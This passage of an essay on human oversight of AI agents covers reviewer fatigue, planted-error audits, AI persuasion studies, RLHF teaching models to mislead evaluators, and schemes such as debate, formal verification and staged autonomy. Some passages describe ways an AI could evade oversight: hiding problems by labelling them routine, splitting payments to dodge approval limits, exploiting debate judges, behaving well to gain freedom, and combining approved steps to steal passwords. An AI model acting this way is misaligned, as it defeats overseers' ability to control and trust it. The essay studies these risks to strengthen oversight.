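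Planting known errors among the requests would make errors less rare and let the employer measure how many the overseer catches. With two planted errors a day, the overseer would see ten for every real one. After five weeks, if the catch rate was around 80%, the employer could estimate it to within about 11 percentage points. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. However, the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of.

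Mitchell and colleagues list many other measures:

- Agents could finish a unit of work and present it as a whole, so that the overseer makes one considered decision instead of 40 hasty ones.
- Software could check whatever needs no judgement, and firm limits on what an agent may do could reduce the number of requests.
- Employers could rotate overseers, enforce breaks, remove targets that reward fast approval, and keep oversight away from anyone who benefits when the AI's work goes through.
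- Employers could also watch for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that take no longer when the work becomes more complex.

These are mostly proposals from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues do not test them on AI agents. They also acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that overseers may learn to game it. For example, a reviewer who knows that the employer times each review can leave the page open without reading it.

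The best evidence that people can do better with less to review comes from breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan, or one in which an AI helped decide which scans needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported procedure cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse, which suggests that the lighter workload did not lead radiologists to miss more tumours.

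Mammography has advantages that much AI oversight lacks. A radiologist can quickly inspect the area the AI has marked, and later screenings and diagnoses show who was right. Giving people fewer decisions is still likely to help elsewhere, but whoever selects those decisions controls which problems people can catch. If an AI agent makes that selection for its own work, it can hide a problem by classifying it as routine.

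### Persuasion

A rested and skilled overseer may still approve bad work if the AI argues for it well enough. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), an AI and paid human persuaders tried to influence people taking a quiz for money. The AI was better than the humans at steering people towards both right and wrong answers.

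*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested leading models against much stronger human opponents. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human opponents shifted opinions, compared with a chat about something else, and how much further AI shifted them.

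| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
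| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but it did not make them significantly more persuasive. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

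The AI seems to have won by giving people more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

Getting an engineer to approve faulty code differs from changing a stranger's mind about politics, because the engineer can run the code and has a duty to be suspicious. But knowledge alone gave limited protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The effect also fell from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading matters a great deal for elections but little for oversight, because an overseer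 only has to be convinced for long enough to approve the code.

Limiting how much an AI can write to its overseer is therefore a promising precaution. For example, the AI could have 50 words to justify a request and put its evidence in a separate file. But an overseer may need a long explanation to understand a complicated change, and participants felt they learned less from the slowed-down AI. A short message can also mislead, and the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

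Training can make an AI more convincing without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. The researchers trained small models this way and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for questions about long stories and 18 for computer programs. A method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity had worked on models deliberately trained to deceive, but it did not work on these.

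Mitchell and colleagues worry that tired overseers make this worse, because developers may use their approvals as training data. Suppose alert reviewers approve 80% of sound answers that admit their uncertainties and 20% of flawed answers that read smoothly, while tired reviewers approve 60% of the sound answers and 80% of the flawed ones. If more than three-quarters of the reviews come from tired people, reviewers approve the flawed answers more often overall, and training favours those answers. The model then becomes harder to check, which tires the next reviewers more. Mitchell and colleagues offer this feedback loop as an argument. The study by Wen and colleagues supports only part of it, because its participants were short of time but not necessarily exhausted.

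To break the loop, a developer could ask rested experts to re-examine a random sample of approvals, with plenty of time and without the AI's explanations. It could then train only on approvals from reviewers who did well in this check. Where success is visible, the developer could also wait to see whether the work succeeded before rewarding it.

### Which advantages are most exposed

Skill is the most vulnerable human advantage, because all four of these conditions weaken it. The benefit of making different errors from the AI can disappear even faster, because a reviewer who adopts the AI's answer also adopts any errors in it, even if their own ability is intact.

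Local knowledge is less vulnerable to poor working conditions. An auditor who counted 400 crates this morning will not easily believe a report of 600, however tired they are and however fluent the report. But this knowledge helps only if the auditor has time to use it, and someone with 29 seconds per request may never connect the crates they counted with the figure on the screen.

How well physical control works depends on the rule for using it. A technician who must cut the power whenever a meter passes a limit needs little skill and has little to read. If the technician may make exceptions, an AI can argue for one, so any request for an exception should go to somebody else who has no contact with the AI.

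A reviewer who has approved 300 requests since the morning still has the same legal right to refuse the next one. The AI Act's requirement for trained overseers with real authority is meant to make that right usable in practice, and *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends adding set procedures for overriding the AI. But none of this gives reviewers more time, and a reviewer who approves everything has no influence on the AI, although they may still be blamed when something goes wrong.

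Working conditions also affect people whose right to decide does not depend on expertise. Patients can refuse an operation without medical skill, and voters can reject an AI's policy without being able to out-argue it, but both need time to think and advice from someone other than the system trying to persuade them. When a patient gives in and signs a consent form after an AI's tenth fluent message, the form is valid, but the signature is weak evidence that they made the choice themselves.

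Planted errors can show whether reviewers, at least, have real authority. Neely would also set thresholds at which the AI must defer. If reviewers catch too few planted errors, the organisation should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and restrict what the AI may do until they catch enough again.

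## What current oversight schemes assume people can do

In oversight schemes for stronger AI, people do an easier job, such as choosing between two arguments or approving a list of principles, instead of judging the AI's work directly. A scheme can fail because people do this job badly, or because doing it well does not control what the AI does.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges which is right. The proposal assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. Suppose one AI's answer rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on ten facts. The judge doesn't have time to check all 1,000 facts, but the opposing AI can attack the claim it thinks is false, then the weakest support for that claim, and finally a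 single fact. The judge only has to check that fact.

However, a dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that neither side can find the false claim in it, even if the opponent is sure there is one. Researchers have proposed debate rules that would limit this problem, but the case for those rules is still mainly theoretical.

Recent evidence that people can pick the better argument is encouraging but weak. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate, and chose again. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group saw a single AI adviser argue for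 one answer, sometimes the wrong one, and their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the main debate group had only about 90 people, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than chance.

Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers weighted each judge's vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting judges discuss a debate added nothing. Confidence was also informative, since judges who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time. But they made up only 28% of the judges, so an organisation that acted only on their verdicts would leave most questions undecided.

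People have done better when they could check part of the argument. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, human debaters argued about long stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single expert. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, which used AI debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Debaters in both studies could show the judges genuine quotations from the story, so the judges' job was partly to compare quotations. That is easier than weighing arguments when there is no agreed text to quote, as with two arguments about a new drug. Earlier research reviewed by Carro and colleagues found that when no material is hidden from the judges, debate does not consistently beat letting them answer directly.

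Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI has had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models were still far more accurate than the people, even allowing for the many misinformed participants the researchers had deliberately included. So the study supports debate as a way to correct people's mistakes, but an organisation that only wanted the right answers to these questions would have done better to ask one of the models.

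Developers would use debate mainly to train AI, so the debaters would have thousands of chances to learn what misleads a judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training with AI feedback.

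### Decomposition

Decomposition divides a task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then combined those summaries into longer ones until a single summary covered the book. People gave feedback on one short text at a time, so they never had to read the whole book.

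Other people, who had read the books, then rated the final summaries. Only about 5% of the summaries scored 6 out of 7, the typical score for summaries written by people. Many read like lists of events. The model was a version of GPT-3, and current models would do much better, but the method causes part of the problem, because someone who checks a summary of chapter two cannot know that a character's train ticket will matter in chapter thirty.

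The scheme therefore assumes that people can judge the pieces and that good pieces make a good whole. It also matters who divides the work. When an AI did it in the study by Shi and colleagues, people caught fewer of its mistakes.

Small errors can also add up. If a task has 50 pieces and reviewers judge each one correctly 99% of the time, they have only about a 61% chance of judging all 50 correctly. That risk is tolerable in a book summary, where one bad paragraph does limited harm, but not in a safety argument that fails if any step is wrong.

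Steps that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. One reviewer might let an AI read the staff directory, another might approve an email template about password changes, and a third might let it write to every employee. Each decision looks reasonable, but together they let the AI steal passwords. Decomposition was supposed to make it unnecessary for anyone to review the whole plan, but someone still has to do so to catch this kind of attack.

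### Written principles and public input

A developer can also ask people to write the principles an AI should follow. AI raters then apply these principles, called a constitution, during training. The method assumes that people can state their values as general principles, foresee what those principles imply and revise them when the results look wrong.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. In this exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers kept statements with broad support, removed duplicates, reworded the rest as instructions and trained a small version of Claude on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.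 The resulting model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's constitution and showed less social bias on a standard test.

The exercise showed that ordinary people can state values they share. It showed less about values on which they differ, because the researchers left out statements that divided the participants, such as one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Human authority matters most in such conflicts. The researchers also influenced the result by merging and rewording statements.

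People may find it easier to judge examples than to write rules. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to rank answers to sensitive questions. It compared the rankings with its written rules for its models and changed some of the rules people disagreed with. Examples can also reveal conflicts between principles that sound compatible. Most people would want an AI assistant to tell the truth and to keep confidences, but these principles conflict if a man asks the assistant he shares with his wife whether she is planning a surprise party.

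AI can help people find wording they agree on. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, people discussing political questions preferred an AI's statement of their common position to a human mediator's 56% of the time. But an AI that drafts the principles can also change what people think, as the experiments on moral advice showed. Even a good constitution controls an AI only if training makes the AI follow it, so people still have to test how the AI behaves.

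### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software has certain properties. People write a specification, which states those properties in a precise language. An AI then writes the proof, and a small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. People therefore have to understand the specification and have good reason to trust the checker, but they do not have to follow the AI's reasoning.

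Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether any make it crash. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned these tests into specifications that required Claude to prove that a test program would not crash on any input under 64 megabytes. The work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

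The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. Someone who read one line a second for 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to read them. But the requirement that a program not crash fits in a sentence, and a person can decide whether it is worth proving without reading any of the proof.

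A program that never crashes can still be useless. For example, software for unpacking compressed files could return an empty file every time. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with less obvious cases, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect, and proving that a program never crashes does not rule them out.

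A more complete specification gives a stronger guarantee. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that compression code in the Linux operating system follows the published standard for its data format, which engineers had already written in detail. Most organisations have no equally precise description of what they want from an AI.

Even specialists can leave gaps in a specification for a simple task. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) uses the example of a sorting program. The specification requires that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input, and that the program take no more than a certain number of operations. Without the requirement about the items, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Careful readers can miss subtler gaps, so the article recommends small tests. One such test is to try to prove from the specification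 alone that sorting 3, 1, 2 must give 1, 2, 3. The proof will fail if the specification allows any other answer.

The proof may also describe the computer wrongly. Claude's proofs are about a model of a particular processor and operating system, and real machines may differ from it. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong essay, discusses this gap between software and its formal model. One reader replied that programmers could narrow the gap by writing software in the language of a proof system such as Lean. But the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified compression program exposed a memory error in the Lean software it relied on.

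Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the examples above support their claim. An AI could suggest missing requirements, but people would still have to decide which ones they want.

### Staged autonomy

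Under staged autonomy, an AI agent starts with little freedom and gains more as its record improves, but people still approve the actions that matter most. Singapore's government framework for AI agents recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has marked in advance. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked users to confirm actions with real consequences, required them to watch while it used sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

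The scheme assumes that people can pick the right points for approval. Let *q* be the chance that an action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions a reviewer catches, and *L* the harm from a wrong action. A review is worthwhile if it costs less than *qcL*. If one action in 10,000 is wrong, reviewers catch 40% of those, and each review costs £2, then review is worthwhile only where a wrong action would cause more than £50,000 of harm.

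People can often estimate *L* without understanding the AI. They know, for example, that a deleted file may be gone for good and that a draft email can wait. They are much worse at estimating *q* for a system that knows more than they do, so they should decide which actions need approval mainly by the possible harm. An agent could still avoid approval by dividing a large action into small ones. If payments over £100 need approval, it could make 100 payments of £99, so the limit should apply to totals as well as single payments.

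A good record is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If an agent takes *n* independent actions with no serious failure, its rate of serious failure is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So 3,000 such actions support a claim of fewer than one serious failure in 1,000, but only if later actions resemble the earlier ones. They would not if the agent was behaving well just to gain more freedom.

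Anthropic's data on the use of its agents suggest that people oversee them differently as they gain experience. Experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but they also interrupt more often. They may be learning where to look, which the scheme depends on, but the frequency of interruptions does not show whether they come at the right moments. Developers can make mistakes in timing less harmful by designing actions that people can undo.

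The schemes ask for quite different abilities, and the evidence for those abilities is uneven:

| Scheme | What people must do | Evidence that they can | How it can fail anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Recognise the better argument | 57.6% right after a debate, in the study by Carro and colleagues; 84–88% when debaters could quote a hidden text | Neither debater finds the flaw |
| Decomposition | Judge small pieces | People could give useful feedback on short passages, but few of the book summaries were as good as a person's | Good pieces make a bad whole |
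| Written principles | State and revise their values | About 1,000 people agreed on a list that left out what divided them | The AI misapplies the principles |
| Formal verification | State what they want proved | Good for narrow properties such as not crashing; even careful readers miss gaps in fuller specifications | The real computer differs from the model |
| Staged autonomy | Choose where approval matters | People can often recognise irreversible actions; little evidence about their timing | Small actions add up to a large one |

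### A worked case: benefit claims

Suppose a government agency uses an AI to decide 10,000 disability benefit claims a month, and the AI is more accurate overall than the agency's caseworkers. The agency could combine several oversight schemes and assign each part of oversight to whoever is best at it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, a much simpler automated system, shows why accurate calculation would not be enough. From 2015 to 2019 it looked for benefit overpayments by taking people's annual income from tax records and assuming they had earned it evenly through the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed unemployment benefit for six months, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people. A formal proof that the software followed its specification would not have helped them, because the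 rule itself was wrong. The claimants knew when they had worked, but they had to prove it themselves, sometimes years later.

The agency in this example might divide the work as follows:

| Part of oversight | Who does it | Their advantage | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments | Parliament, after public hearings | The right to decide for everyone | Examples of the decisions each option would produce |
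| State what the software must always do | Benefit lawyers, with programmers | Knowledge of what the law is meant to achieve | Test cases that expose gaps |
| Correct the facts | The claimant, with an adviser | Knowledge of their own life | The file, before the decision |
| Check claims in person | A visiting assessor | Physical presence | Random visits the AI cannot predict |
| Judge doubtful evidence | An experienced caseworker | Different mistakes from the AI's | The original evidence, without the AI's verdict |
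| Look for patterns of error | Statisticians | Data on thousands of claims | Later outcomes and appeal results |
| Hear appeals | An independent tribunal | Legal authority | Time, and power to overturn the decision |
| Suspend refusals | A named senior official | Authority and control of the system | Clear conditions and a switch the AI cannot reach |

Lawyers and programmers could require, for example, that payment software never pay less than the legal minimum and never refuse a claim without giving a reason. Claude or another AI could then prove that the software met these requirements. Nobody could write a similar specification for whether a claimant's pain makes work impossible, because deciding this requires evidence from the claimant and often a judgement about how much disability the law should cover.

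Under staged autonomy, the agency could let the AI approve claims but require a caseworker to confirm each refusal. The agency may be able to recover a mistaken payment, but a mistaken refusal could leave someone unable to pay the rent. If the AI recommends 2,000 refusals a month, ten caseworkers would each review about ten a day, which allows about 48 minutes per claim. The agency should also check a sample of approvals, because fraudsters would soon learn if approvals went unchecked. Sending caseworkers only the claims that the AI rated as uncertain would save time but miss the mistakes it made with high confidence.

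Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers that fit this arrangement. Caseworkers provide real-time oversight by correcting single decisions before they do harm. Statisticians provide systemic oversight by finding patterns that call for changes to the AI or the way people use it. Compliance officers would make sure the agency met its legal duties. When the researchers applied the framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. One named official should therefore be responsible for suspending refusals, with a deputy to cover absences.

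The framework also sets conditions that the agency can check for every role. Overseers need to receive the right information, be able to notice it and interpret it correctly, and have the authority and practical means to act on it. A caseworker who sees only the AI's summary of a medical file lacks the right information. An official who needs a minister's permission to suspend refusals may have a working switch but cannot use it in time.

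The agency cannot rely on appeals to measure its mistakes. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 monthly refusals are wrong, but only one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins. The agency would see 20 successful appeals and might conclude that 1% of refusals were wrong, when the true figure was 10%. It could get a better estimate by having different caseworkers decide 200 randomly chosen refused claims again, without seeing the first decision. If they judged correctly, they would find about 20 mistakes, which would put the error rate at about 10%, give or take four percentage points.

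### When to stop relying on the reviewers

The agency also has to check that its caseworkers still improve decisions. It can plant fictional claims with known errors, such as a missing medical letter or a payment rule from the wrong year. Someone independent of the caseworkers' managers should prepare these claims, partly from mistakes the AI has made. The AI should not be able to tell which claims are fictional, because it could otherwise hint at the answer.

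The pass mark and the number of planted errors both need to be chosen carefully. If a group of caseworkers must catch at least 35 of 50 planted errors, a group that normally catches 80% will fail by bad luck about 3% of the time, and a group that normally catches half will pass about 0.3% of the time. With only ten planted errors and a pass mark of seven, the weaker group would pass about 17% of the time.

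The agency can estimate how many real errors caseworkers are missing, including kinds that nobody thought to plant, by having two of them check the same claims separately. Suppose one finds 30 real errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. If they work independently and every error is equally easy to find, the total is about 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they have found 36, so about four remain. But some errors are hard for everyone to find, so the true total is probably higher. Adding a reviewer with a different background would help, since two people with the same training are likely to miss the same things.

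The agency should also compare the accuracy of caseworkers who see the AI's verdict, caseworkers who don't, and the AI alone. It can assign claims to the two groups of caseworkers at random and have an expert panel determine the right answers from the full files, without knowing who decided what. Real claimants would still get their decisions in the normal way. The agency needs separate results for the claims that the AI got wrong, because overall accuracy can hide errors that caseworkers would have corrected if they hadn't seen the AI's verdict.

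Such a comparison requires many claims. If unaided caseworkers catch 60% of the AI's errors and those who see its verdict catch 40%, the agency needs about 97 AI errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the AI is wrong on 3% of claims, finding that many errors takes about 3,200 claims per group, or more than three months' work for ten caseworkers. The agency could save most of that time by using old claims in which the AI's error has since come to light, although those errors may be easier to catch than the ones nobody has found.

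Before it sees any results, the agency should decide what would make it stop relying on caseworkers. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. It could continue relying on them only if new tests every three months support doing so, and repeat the tests immediately whenever it installs a new model or gives the AI new data. It could also reconsider if the caseworkers fail the planted-error test, or if the AI alone makes better decisions than the AI and caseworkers together in two consecutive tests.

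If caseworkers miss too many serious errors, the agency should restrict what the AI may decide. If they mainly change correct decisions to wrong ones, the agency should stop letting them change routine decisions, but claimants should keep their right to appeal however accurate caseworkers are. If the AI's error rate is also too high, the agency may have to suspend refusals and pay claimants in the meantime. It should set money aside for this from the start, because officials are unlikely to stop the system if they cannot afford to.
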